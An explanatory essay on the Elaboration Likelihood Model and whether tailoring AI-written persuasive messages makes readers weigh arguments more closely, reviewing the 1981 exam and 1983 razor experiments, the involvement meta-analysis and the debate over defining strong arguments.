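# Does personal relevance make people think harder about AI-written persuasive messages? The Elaboration Likelihood Model and the evidence

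## What the Elaboration Likelihood Model claims about personal relevance

The Elaboration Likelihood Model is a psychological theory of how messages change people's minds. The social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and much research on persuasion still uses it. According to the theory, people sometimes weigh the arguments in a message and sometimes rely on something simpler, such as the standing of the person who signed it. They are more likely to weigh the arguments when the issue affects their own lives.

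Language models have given the theory a new use because they make it cheap to write a different message for each reader. Suppose a university wants its students to support a tuition rise next autumn. It could send everyone the same letter, or it could give a language model a few facts about each student and send thousands of different letters. A nursing student with a loan would read about clinical placements and bursaries, while a law student would read about the library. If the nursing student ends up more favourable to the rise than the standard letter would have left her, the tailoring may have made her weigh the arguments, or it may only have made her like the letter more. The Elaboration Likelihood Model allows both explanations, though researchers often cite it for the first.

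### How a language model fits a message to its reader

Tailoring means fitting a message to facts about its reader. Tailored messages are usually compared with generic ones, which are written without any information about the individual. With a language model, tailoring mostly means putting these facts in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes. In the first study of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments on political conversations, the researchers added only two items to each prompt: the participant's attitude to the issue on a scale from 0 to 100, and the participant's written explanation of that attitude.

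In later studies from the same work, the researchers built tailoring into the training by training models further on conversations, about half of which came with a profile of the participant. The profile included age, education, party, political knowledge and how important the person found the issue. The researchers used similar data to train a reward model, which scores possible replies so that the system can pick the most persuasive one. The university would need only the simple version, which is to give a model the case for the rise, the student's course and finances, and an instruction to write to her.

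However, a tailored letter may differ from a generic one in more than its relevance to the reader. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), an audit of demographic targeting, warns that a model given a reader's age or gender may change how forcefully it writes as well as what it writes about, and may rely on stereotypes to do so. If the letters to young men are simply written more confidently, their success isn't evidence about the effect of relevance.

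Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) argued in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that language models remove the old limit on personalized messaging, the labour of writing every version. How much tailoring adds to a good generic message is still disputed, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes, but the ease of producing tailored messages has alone been enough to raise both alarm and hope.

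The alarm is about manipulation, which Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes from persuasion. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested 233 people on financial and emotional decisions because they feared that AI systems could exploit cognitive biases and emotional weak points. Careful reading doesn't fully protect readers, since they can reason well from false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model, and found that the model could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it.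 Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

The same abilities could serve charities and health campaigns. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* lists encouraging therapy attendance, vaccination and energy saving among the possible uses of persuasive messages. AI persuasion may matter less in practice than in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence of such effects outside studies.

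### Attitudes, routes and cues

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) define an attitude as a general evaluation of a person, object or issue, and persuasion as any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication. The student's attitude is how good or bad she thinks the tuition rise is. Signing a petition against it is a behaviour, which her attitude may or may not predict.

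By the 1970s, researchers had found that almost every feature of a message increased persuasion in some experiments, had no effect in others and reduced it in still others. Even an expert source, which one would expect to help, sometimes reduced persuasion. To explain these conflicting results, Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the same feature affects persuasion in different ways depending on how much thinking the audience does.

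Elaboration is the model's term for this careful thought about information that bears on the issue, particularly the arguments in the message. The nursing student reads that the rise will pay for more placement supervisors. She remembers how long she waited for a placement last spring, and she works out how many extra shifts she will have to work to pay the new fee. Elaboration differs from merely taking in the text because the reader adds thoughts of her own, such as this memory and this calculation. If weighing the arguments in this way changes her attitude, she has followed the central route. If her attitude changes with little weighing, perhaps because an economics professor signed the letter, she has followed the peripheral route. The signature is then a cue, a feature that can persuade without any weighing of the arguments.

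Elaboration means thinking about the merits of what a message proposes, so not all mental effort counts. The student might spend ten minutes wondering why an economist would back the rise, decide that he is arguing against his own interests, and trust him for that reason. Petty and Cacioppo count this as the peripheral route, however hard she thought, because she didn't think about the merits of the rise. A long reading time is therefore not by itself good evidence of elaboration.

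The names of the routes suggest a fork in the road, but they mark the ends of a continuum. At one end the reader gives the arguments no thought at all; at the other she examines every one and fits the results into what she already believes. Most reading falls somewhere between. As scrutiny increases, arguments count for relatively more and cues for relatively less, so a moderately attentive student may respond both to the placement figures and to the signature. (A rival theory, the heuristic-systematic model, draws a similar line, while the later "unimodel" denies that persuasion needs two kinds of process.)

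Elaboration requires both motivation and ability. Personal relevance, the degree to which an issue has consequences for the reader's own life, is probably the source of motivation that researchers have studied most. It is called involvement in early papers. Motivation also varies because some people enjoy thinking more than others do. Ability depends on time, background knowledge, a text the reader can follow, and freedom from distraction. A student who cares a great deal about fees but cannot make sense of university accounts may have to rely on the professor's signature.

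In this theory, an argument is any information that lets a person judge the proposal on the points that matter to them, so what counts as an argument varies between readers. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a cigarette advertisement set in rugged mountain country. The scenery is relevant information about the brand to a teenage smoker who cares about image, but at most a pleasant cue to an older non-smoker. Similarly, a paragraph on placement supervisors helps the nursing student judge the merits of the rise, whereas a law student may notice only that the letter contains plenty of reasons.

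Argument quality also depends on the audience. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) defines arguments as strong if they produce mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think carefully about them, and weak if they produce mostly unfavourable ones. Researchers determine this by testing the arguments beforehand, not by applying rules of logic. Both sets must support the same conclusion. For a fee rise, "The rise will halve the wait for placements" might prove strong, and "The university down the road charges more" weak. Researchers then use the difference in persuasion between the strong and weak versions to gauge how much readers are thinking.

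### The four claims behind the case for tailoring

To say that the tailored letter made the student think harder, and that this produced a more favourable and more lasting attitude, is to rely on four separate claims:

Claim 1: Tailoring raises perceived relevance, that is, how relevant readers say the message is to them.

Claim 2: Relevance raises elaboration.

Claim 3: Elaboration raises persuasion only if the arguments are strong.

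Claim 4: Attitudes formed by elaboration last longer and resist attack better than attitudes formed from cues.

The first claim is not part of the original model, so it needs its own evidence. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* cites earlier research for the view that matching a message to a reader's traits can increase perceived relevance. Matching may not always do so, since a letter can name the student's course correctly and still focus on something she does not care about.

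The second claim is central to the model, but AI research uses it differently from how it was first stated. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) hypothesised that people weigh arguments when the topic has high personal relevance and rely on cues when it has little. Tailoring changes the message but not the topic, so the rise will cost the nursing student the same whichever letter she opens.

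Briñol and Petty (2015), in *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, take the broader view that linking a message to almost any aspect of the self, such as values or identity, can increase thinking. They expect this mainly when other circumstances have not already made the amount of thinking very high or very low. A reader who is giving the message little thought may use the match itself as a cue, reasoning that "if it links to me or my values, it must be good". If she is already thinking hard, a match may make her thoughts more favourable to the message without making her think more. A real tuition rise next autumn would probably have the student's full attention anyway, so a tailored opening paragraph would add little.

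Relevance does not make people impartial either. Petty and Cacioppo expect a couple comparing mortgages to think fairly objectively, because the couple wants the best loan and does not mind which bank provides it. They expect more biased thinking when one of the possible conclusions is threatening. The student stands to lose money, so she may read closely to find fault.

Summaries of the theory tend to omit its third claim, that relevance does not always raise persuasion. According to Petty and Briñol, relevance leads people to examine the evidence, which persuades them more if it is strong and less if it is weak. Suppose the letter's main argument is that the university down the road charges more. A student who skims the letter may defer to the economist, but one who reads it properly will notice that the comparison leaves out what the extra money would buy, and may end up more opposed than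 before.

*Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads*, a study of advertisements for Somali American adolescents, offers the model as one plausible explanation for the success of individualised health messages. On this account, relevance leads to critical thinking, which is associated with more robust changes in behaviour. This leaves out the model's condition that the arguments be strong. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that tailored arguments should do better with reflective readers. That is reasonable if the tailored arguments hold up under reflection, but reflective readers are also the most likely to notice when an argument merely sounds personal. *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) describes cases in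 which tailoring backfired.

A tailored message may persuade more without making people think harder. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies. The paper describes its findings as consistent with the model's prediction that people process self-relevant messages more deeply, but it leaves the psychological mechanism to future research. People could have given more because they thought more deeply about good arguments, because they felt warmer towards the appeal, or because the arguments suited them better and needed no more thought than the generic ones. The amount donated cannot show which explanation is right.

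The fourth claim explains why the route a reader takes matters even when the immediate change in attitude is the same. Petty and Cacioppo reason that someone who examines each argument repeatedly draws on what she knows about the subject, which ties her beliefs together and makes the resulting attitude easier to recall and defend. She may also be more confident in a view she remembers thinking through. Briñol and Petty describe a 2013 test by Cárdaba and colleagues, in which strong arguments in favour of a minority group reduced prejudice equally under high-thinking and low-thinking conditions. The reductions that came from more thinking lasted longer and were more resistant to later attack.

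Attitudes formed from cues can also last, but Petty and Cacioppo think they need constant reminders, which is one reason for repeating advertisements. Reminders used to be expensive, but a university that can generate a new letter to every student each week might maintain such attitudes for as long as it needed to.

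## How the prediction was first tested, 1979 to 1986

The experiments that established the Elaboration Likelihood Model mainly tested Claim 2, that relevance raises elaboration. Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues had to make an issue matter more to some participants than to others while keeping everything else the same. They also had to find out how much the participants were thinking, which nobody can observe directly.

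### Changing the stakes and keeping the message

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) explained in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* why comparing people who already care about an issue with people who don't is a poor way to test the effect of relevance. The two groups may also differ in how much they know and how extreme their attitudes are, and any of these differences could explain why they respond differently to a message. Comparing an important issue with a trivial one has a similar flaw, because the issues also differ in other ways.

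The researchers preferred a procedure that Apsler and Sears had used in 1968. Everyone receives the same message about a change in university rules. Beforehand, the experimenters tell some students that the change will come while they are still enrolled, and tell the others that it will come after they have graduated. Applied to the tuition rise, half the students would learn that fees go up next autumn and half that they go up in ten years, and both halves would then read the same letter. If chance decides who hears which date, the groups should be alike on average in knowledge and prior attitude, so a difference in their responses can be put down to the date. (Tailoring, by contrast, changes the letter.)

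In their 1981 experiment, Petty and colleagues told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor wanted recommendations for policy changes, and that the psychology department was helping by rating recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. This cover story gave the students a reason to listen while hiding the experimenters' interest in persuasion. Half the students read that the changes would take effect the following year, and the other half read that they would take effect in ten years. Each student then listened over headphones to a man arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

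Afterwards the experimenters asked students how likely it was that the exam would be introduced while they were still at Missouri. On a scale from 1 to 11, the next-year group averaged 5.5 and the ten-year group 2.7. The manipulation therefore worked, but even the high-relevance group was far from certain that they would have to take the exam.

Relevance here means consequences for the person. The researchers distinguished it from concern about the impression one's answer makes. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) later divided involvement into three kinds.

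### Thought listing and the choice of arguments

Thought listing is a direct way to find out what people think about a message. Participants write down the thoughts they had while reading or listening, and judges then code each one, often as favourable to the proposal, unfavourable or neutral. If the nursing student wrote "shorter waits for placements would help me", a judge would code it as favourable. "I can't take on more shifts" would be unfavourable, and "this letter is too long" would be neutral.

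Researchers can count the thoughts on the lists that concern the merits of the proposal, since people should have more of these when they elaborate more. They can also check how well the balance of favourable and unfavourable thoughts predicts each person's attitude, since an attitude formed by weighing arguments should follow from what the person thought of them. In two 1979 papers, Petty and Cacioppo found that thoughts about the message correlated more closely with agreement when the issue was personally important.

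The researchers used the same technique to choose the arguments for the 1981 experiment. In a pretest, people had responded to the strong arguments mainly with favourable thoughts and to the weak ones mainly with objections. One strong argument was that comprehensive exams had reversed a decline in standardised test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the message's author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic post. The two messages were equally long, with eight arguments each, and pretest ratings showed no difference in how hard they were to follow.

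One of the 1979 papers, *Issue Involvement Can Increase or Decrease Persuasion by Enhancing Message-Relevant Cognitive Responses*, tested strong and weak arguments at different levels of personal relevance. Greater relevance made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. *Hedonic vs. epistemic goals in processing persuasive communications* describes the same pattern in its summary of the early research.

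This departed from what most social psychologists then believed. Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues had argued in their social judgment theory that people highly involved in an issue find a wider range of positions unacceptable, so they are generally harder to persuade. If the 1979 result is right, earlier researchers who used mediocre messages could easily have mistaken close scrutiny for stubbornness.

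### The argument-quality test

The gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments gives researchers a way to detect thinking without relying on what people report, because someone who ignores the arguments cannot tell the two sets apart. If relevance makes people think more, the gap should therefore be wider when relevance is high:

$$\text{Contrast} = (\text{strong} - \text{weak})_{\text{high relevance}} - (\text{strong} - \text{weak})_{\text{low relevance}}$$

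Each term is the average attitude of one group after the message, so the test needs at least four groups. A positive contrast indicates that relevance increased scrutiny of the arguments, and a negative contrast indicates that relevance reduced it.

The table below gives made-up results for the tuition letter, with higher numbers meaning more support for the rise. In the second row, relevance makes students think harder. In the third, it acts only as a cue, so students like the letter better because it concerns them but don't think any harder about its arguments.

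| Hypothetical case | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low relevance | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| High relevance, more thinking | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| High relevance, cue only | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.75 |

When relevance increases thinking, the gap grows from 0.5 to 2.0, so the contrast is 1.5. Average support falls from 5.25 to 5.0, because support for the weak letter falls by one point while support for the strong one rises by half a point. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that relevance had slightly reduced support, and would miss the large change in how students read the letters.

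When relevance is only a cue, both letters gain half a point. Average support rises, but the gap between the letters stays at 0.5, so the contrast is zero. Suppose the university tests only its strong letter. Support rises from 5.5 to 6.0 whether students are thinking harder or merely like the letter more. Adding participants would not separate these explanations, because that requires comparing the strong letter with the weak one.

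Because the contrast combines the sampling error of four group averages, its standard error is twice that of a simple comparison between two halves of the same sample. Detecting a contrast therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

A contrast near zero is also harder to interpret than a positive one. Students may have been thinking as hard as they could at both levels of relevance. Or the threat of higher fees may have made them look for objections to both letters, which would lower support for strong and weak arguments alike even though the students were thinking more.

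### The exam experiment of 1981

Chaiken (1980) had already published evidence that seemed to support two routes. People highly involved in an issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference. People with low involvement were persuaded more by a likable communicator, and the number of arguments did not affect them.

Petty and colleagues thought Chaiken's evidence was suggestive but inconclusive, because a listener can notice that a message has many arguments without considering any of them, and may just want to be on the side that has more. The number of arguments could therefore be a cue, and Chaiken's results might show only that involved people use one cue and uninvolved people another. Petty and colleagues removed this ambiguity by giving everyone eight arguments and varying their quality.

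They also varied the source. They told half the students that the recording was based on a report by a local high school class, and the other half that it was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton education professor. With two dates, two sets of arguments and two sources, the experiment had eight groups. After the recording, students rated comprehensive exams on several scales, which the researchers combined into one standardised score. Positive numbers in the table mean more favourable attitudes.

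| Message | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, non-expert source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to sit the exam, the gap in attitudes between strong and weak arguments was about 1.1, averaged over the two sources. Among those who would have left long before it began, the gap was about 0.3, or roughly 0.8 smaller. The source mattered more when the exam was distant. The Carnegie Commission's advantage over the high-school class was then about 0.7, compared with 0.1 when the exam was close. Relevance made almost no difference to average attitudes, which were close to zero in both groups.

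A comparison group of 18 students, who gave their opinions without hearing any message, averaged −0.18. Only two of the eight experimental groups were significantly more favourable than this, and both had heard strong arguments for an exam due next year. In the two groups that heard weak arguments from the high-school class, attitudes were lower than in the comparison group, though the differences were not significant. (The researchers added the comparison group about two years later, at the suggestion of the journal's reviewers.)

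The evidence is better for the arguments than for the source. The interaction between relevance and source expertise only just reached statistical significance. In the ten-year condition, strong arguments from the high-school class were about half a point more persuasive than weak ones from the same class. The expert's advantage over the class when the arguments were strong was just as large, and neither difference was significant. These results therefore don't show that students with nothing at stake ignored the arguments altogether.

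Argument quality also affected how students judged the source. On an 11-point scale, those who heard strong arguments rated the author's qualifications at 7.6, compared with 4.9 for those who heard weak arguments. The label meant to change perceived expertise raised the ratings only from 5.7 to 6.8, so the expertise manipulation was fairly weak.

The objection to Chaiken's experiment may also apply to this one, though with less force. The strong message relied on statistics and other data, and the weak message on quotations, opinions and examples. A student could have preferred the strong message by following the rule that numbers mean good evidence, without thinking about what the numbers showed. If students apply this rule more when an issue matters to them, that would also widen the gap between the two messages. Scrutiny seems a more natural explanation, given how feeble the story about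 the author's friend is, but the experiment cannot rule out the alternative.

Memory does not explain the results. The researchers gave students four minutes to write down all the arguments they could remember. Relevance had no effect on how many they recalled, and students who recalled more were no more likely to agree. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo later drew a comparison with a student who takes a test without caring about the subject. He may understand and remember every question but still choose "b" because he has already marked "c" twice.

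Petty and colleagues suggested that relevance makes people think more because they benefit from being right about things that affect their own lives, whereas weighing arguments on other matters is often not worth the effort. People may also find it easier to judge arguments on subjects that concern them, because they have thought about them before. Random assignment should have made prior knowledge equal in the two groups, so the researchers considered motivation the more likely explanation in this experiment.

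### The razor advertisements of 1983

The same pattern might not hold for advertisements, where the stakes are a few dollars and most people are barely paying attention. Petty and Cacioppo tried a shampoo advertisement in 1980, with mixed results. As they had predicted, the quality of the arguments mattered more when the shampoo was going on sale locally. But they had not expected the attractiveness of the people in the advertisement to matter equally whether or not the shampoo was relevant. After seeing this result, they offered the plausible explanation that the models' hair was itself evidence about the shampoo, so careful readers had a good reason to consider it.

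For the next experiment, Petty and colleagues therefore looked for a cue that could not reasonably count as evidence, and chose sports celebrities endorsing a disposable razor. Preliminary testing indicated that most people considered the endorsers' fame irrelevant to a razor's merits, though they liked the celebrities more than they liked ordinary people.

The researchers gave 160 Missouri undergraduates a booklet of twelve magazine advertisements, ten of them real. The sixth was for an invented product, the Edge razor. The booklet's cover promised each student a free gift. In the high-relevance condition, the student would choose a brand of disposable razor, and a note before the Edge advertisement said the product would soon be on sale in the student's city. In the low-relevance condition, the gift was toothpaste, and the note said Edge was being tested only on the East Coast.

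Each version of the advertisement made five claims, which the researchers had chosen after testing a range of arguments on other undergraduates. The strong version described a handle shaped to prevent slipping and a blade that gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak version claimed that the razor came in various colours and that it "floats in water with a minimum of rust". The endorsers were either a well-known golfer and a well-known tennis player or two unfamiliar residents of Bakersfield, California. Students later rated the razor on scales from −4 to +4.

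| Advertisement | Razor as gift (high relevance) | Toothpaste as gift (low relevance) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, celebrities | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Strong arguments, ordinary people | 1.98 | 0.96 |
| Weak arguments, celebrities | −1.36 | 1.21 |
| Weak arguments, ordinary people | −1.10 | −0.12 |

Averaged over the endorsers, the gap in ratings between strong and weak arguments was about 3.1 points for students who were about to choose a razor and 0.9 for those who were not. The difference between these gaps, about 2.3 points, is large on a nine-point scale and much clearer statistically than the result of the exam experiment. Celebrity endorsers raised ratings by about 1.1 points at low relevance and made no significant difference at high relevance. Even at low relevance, students liked the razor significantly more when the arguments were strong, which fits the idea that thinking varies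 by degree better than the idea that people switch between two routes.

Higher relevance lowered the razor's average rating from 0.99 to 0.31. As in the hypothetical tuition letter, the weak advertisements lost more than the strong ones gained. The celebrity advertisement with strong arguments was rated almost the same at both levels of relevance, so an advertiser who tested only that version would have concluded that relevance had no effect. With the same celebrities and weak arguments, higher relevance lowered the rating from 1.21 to −1.36.

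In the thought-listing task, students wrote down an average of only 1.18 thoughts about the razor, and neither relevance nor anything else the researchers varied affected the lists. The researchers blamed this failure on timing, because students listed their thoughts only after looking at all twelve advertisements. Asking right after the sixth would have revealed which one mattered. Students had also rated the razor before listing any thoughts, so some may have written down reasons for their rating. The exam experiment asked students to recall arguments and did not use thought listing. In both experiments, the case that relevance increased thinking therefore rests on the argument-quality test.

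The relevance manipulation was also less clean than a change of date. It changed both the gift and the place of sale, and the booklet contained a toothpaste advertisement, which students expecting toothpaste had good reason to study. Some of the difference in scrutiny could have arisen because those students gave their attention to that page instead. This does little to weaken the claim that people examine what concerns them, but it may make the effect look larger than it would be for someone reading a single letter.

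In the razor experiment, 60 per cent of students who expected to choose a razor recalled the brand name, against 42 per cent of the others, even though relevance made them think less of the razor when the arguments were weak. An advertiser who judged the weak advertisement only by brand recall would have thought that relevance helped it. Students said they were more likely to buy the razor when the arguments were strong, but celebrities had no significant effect on this.

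### When more arguments help

Chaiken's experiment had left open whether a large number of arguments persuades people because they consider each one or because the number impresses them. The effect was already familiar. In one study, described in an article from the Rotman School of Management, people imagined being jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side. The more arguments the prosecution gave, the guiltier they considered the defendant, and more arguments helped the defence in the same way.

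Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, explained how the number of arguments could work as a cue. People who have usually seen good cases made with longer and more detailed arguments may learn the rule that length implies strength. They can then apply that rule to a new message without evaluating its content.

Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984 by having undergraduates read either three or nine arguments for a campus policy. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the policy's relevance to the students was either high or low. If readers treat the number of arguments only as a cue, nine should persuade them more than three, even when all nine are weak. If readers weigh the arguments, six more should help only when they are strong.

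Both patterns appeared, at different levels of relevance. Wood and colleagues report that people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. At high relevance, according to the summary in *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987), the effect of adding arguments depended on their quality. (The 1987 researchers' own comparison of nine arguments with three, all of moderate quality, produced no significant main effect.)

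This supports the criticism of Chaiken's design, because the number of arguments can persuade people who aren't weighing them. If the university adds six poor reasons to its tuition letter, a student who skims it may be impressed by its length, while a student who reads it closely can object to each added reason.

### The statement of 1986

By 1986 Petty and Cacioppo had enough results of this kind to set the theory out formally. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* contains seven postulates, which in plain words are these:

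1. People want to hold correct attitudes.
2. How much they elaborate, and in what way, depends on the person and the situation.
3. A variable can affect attitudes by serving as an argument, by serving as a cue, or by changing how much people think or in which direction.
4. When people think fairly objectively, a variable can increase or reduce their scrutiny of the arguments.
5. When their thinking is biased, a variable can push their thoughts in a favourable or an unfavourable direction.
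6. Cues matter more as scrutiny decreases and less as it increases.
7. Attitude changes that come mostly from weighing arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and resist later persuasion better than changes that come mostly from cues.

The exam and razor experiments were most directly tests of the sixth postulate, and they support it well.

The third postulate lets the theory accommodate findings that fit less neatly. Under it, attractive hair can be a cue in one advertisement and evidence in another, and nine arguments can impress one reader by their number and another by their content. A variable can even have opposite effects on thinking. In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker, rhetorical questions made people think more about a message of low relevance, but disrupted their thinking when relevance was high and they were already paying attention. This flexibility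 makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers say in advance which role a variable will play. In the razor experiment, the researchers did this for the celebrities, after first checking that people considered fame irrelevant to a razor's merits.

These experiments gave much less support to the seventh postulate. Petty and Cacioppo had arrived at the idea of two routes by reviewing earlier research on why some attitude changes last, but the exam and razor experiments measured attitudes only once, within minutes of the message. Neither could show whether the changes lasted or would survive a counterargument. The razor experiment offers a hint about behaviour, although no student actually bought a razor. Attitudes towards the razor correlated with the stated intention to buy it at 0.59 among students who were about to choose a razor and at 0.36 among the others, a difference that fell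 just short of the usual threshold for significance.

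## Disputes over involvement, argument quality and replication, 1989 onward

Johnson and Eagly's 1989 meta-analysis combined 38 studies that compared people with high and low involvement in an issue. On average, highly involved people moved 0.21 standard deviations less towards the message's position. This appears to support Sherif's view that involvement makes people hard to persuade, but the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and Johnson and Eagly suspected that psychologists had been using "involvement" to mean several different things.

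### Three kinds of involvement

Johnson and Eagly sorted the studies by which part of a person's self-image the issue touched. They called involvement outcome-relevant when the issue affects something a person hopes to get fairly soon, such as a degree. Petty and Cacioppo had mostly tested this kind, as in the exam and razor experiments.

Involvement is value-relevant when an issue touches a person's enduring values, as abortion does for many people. Sherif and his followers had studied this kind of involvement, often by comparing people who rated an issue as important with people who did not.

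Involvement is impression-relevant when people expect others to learn their opinion and care how it will make them look. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) told high-involvement participants that they would discuss the topic at a later session. By this classification, Chaiken's result and the exam result concern different kinds of involvement.

The table gives the effect of high compared with low involvement in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that the more involved people moved further towards the message. (Two studies appear in two rows.)

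| Kind of involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The outcome-relevant studies fit the model. When people had a stake in the outcome, strong arguments persuaded them more and weak ones less, and the two effects cancelled out when averaged. When their values were at stake, people resisted strong arguments as well as weak ones. People who expected an audience were slightly less persuaded regardless of argument strength, perhaps because a moderate position is easier to defend in front of others, but this result comes from only five studies.

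### One process or several

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 with *Involvement and Persuasion: Tradition Versus Integration*. They argued that the model needs only one kind of personal relevance, which makes people think more whether it comes from outcomes or from values. People with strong values on an issue also tend to know more about it and to hold firmer views. When they think hard about a message they disagree with, they produce more objections. On this account, their resistance to the message comes from biased thinking, which the model already allows for.

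The meta-analysis itself offers some support for this. The contrast used in the argument-quality test can be rearranged, with S and W for the average attitudes after strong and weak arguments:

$$(S_{\text{high}} - W_{\text{high}}) - (S_{\text{low}} - W_{\text{low}}) = (S_{\text{high}} - S_{\text{low}}) - (W_{\text{high}} - W_{\text{low}})$$

The right-hand side is the strong-arguments column of the table minus the weak-arguments column. This difference is about 0.57 for outcome-relevant involvement, 0.30 for value-relevant involvement and zero for impression-relevant involvement. People with values at stake may therefore have distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments even while they resisted both, as one would expect if they were thinking harder and with a bias.

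I would not lean on the figure of 0.30, however.

Most of the value-relevant studies did not vary argument quality, so the comparison of strong and weak arguments is largely between different studies. Afterwards, 182 students rated the arguments used in these studies. The "weak" arguments in the value-relevant studies also scored higher than those in the outcome-relevant studies, averaging 7.9 against 6.9 on a 15-point scale.

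The rejoinder, *Involvement and Persuasion: Types, Traditions, and the Evidence*, appeared the same year and kept the distinction. Johnson and Eagly had already answered part of the objection in 1989, arguing that researchers had measured value-relevant involvement in several ways, each with its own possible flaws, so a critic would need a separate explanation for each. They granted that an account based on biased thinking could in principle reduce the two kinds of involvement to one, but considered it premature because nobody had tested its assumptions. They also conceded that the value-relevant studies used topics people knew more about, and that a meta-analysis cannot separate the effects of values from those of knowledge.

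A Purdue dissertation supervised by Eagly, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, tested the role of knowledge in two experiments. In the first, outcome relevance widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments only among people who said they knew little about the topic. The second found the same pattern when the experimenter varied how much people knew. These results support Petty and Cacioppo's account because they suggest that knowledge matters apart from values. But they also narrow the claim, since relevance may increase scrutiny mainly while people are still forming an opinion.

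### Why political topics may be different

Of the 20 outcome-relevant studies, 16 used college issues, including 11 that used comprehensive exams. Only one used a question of social policy, compared with 13 of the 15 value-relevant studies. The evidence that relevance helps strong arguments therefore comes almost entirely from topics that participants had hardly considered before, while most of the evidence on political topics shows resistance. Johnson and Eagly suspected that when a message threatens people's core values, the urge to defend their attitudes would outweigh any effect of outcomes.

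An issue can also change from one kind to the other. In an experiment Rhine and Severance published in 1970, the high-involvement topic was a tuition increase at the University of California, where the participants were students. Johnson and Eagly classified the topic as value-relevant, though it would seem clearly outcome-relevant, because the governor, the press and the university's regents were all arguing about tuition at the time, and students had marched on the state Capitol. The experiment found unusually strong resistance, but its low-involvement group read about a different issue, which makes the result harder to interpret.

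The nursing student's tuition letter could fail in the same way. If she sees the rise as an attack on public education, a paragraph about placements gives her a reason to support it but doesn't address her objection, so she may read the paragraph closely and still reject it.

A researcher who finds that relevance doesn't increase persuasion on a political topic therefore needs to know what kind of involvement the participants had. In *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, Cho and Boster (2005) showed that a questionnaire can distinguish the kinds. They asked 283 students about abortion, the death penalty, marijuana, jeans and toothpaste. Outcome-relevant involvement best predicted looking for information, while both value-relevant and outcome-relevant involvement were associated with more extreme attitudes.

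These findings do not show that mentioning a reader's values must backfire. The meta-analysis left out messages that agreed with participants' existing views, and it mostly compared people who cared about an issue with people who did not. The studies did not test a letter that appeals to the student's belief in public education as a reason to accept the rise.

### Is the definition of a strong argument circular?

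Critics say that defining strong arguments by the favourable thoughts they produce guarantees that they will persuade better than weak ones when people think hard. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) quotes a version of this objection that Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, made in 1990. O'Keefe points out that if strong arguments persuaded people no better than weak ones did, even when people thought hard about the message, researchers would decide that the arguments were not really strong and weak, or that people were not really thinking, rather than conclude that the theory had failed. They would do so because strong arguments, by definition, do better when people think.

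O'Keefe is largely right about people who are thinking hard. Finding that strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones is a check on the materials and provides little evidence about the theory.

The defence is that pretesting the arguments on other people can show which tuition letter is stronger, but not whether a student who expects to pay next autumn will read it more closely than one who will have graduated. The prediction about relevance could still be wrong if the stronger letter's advantage turned out to be the same for both students.

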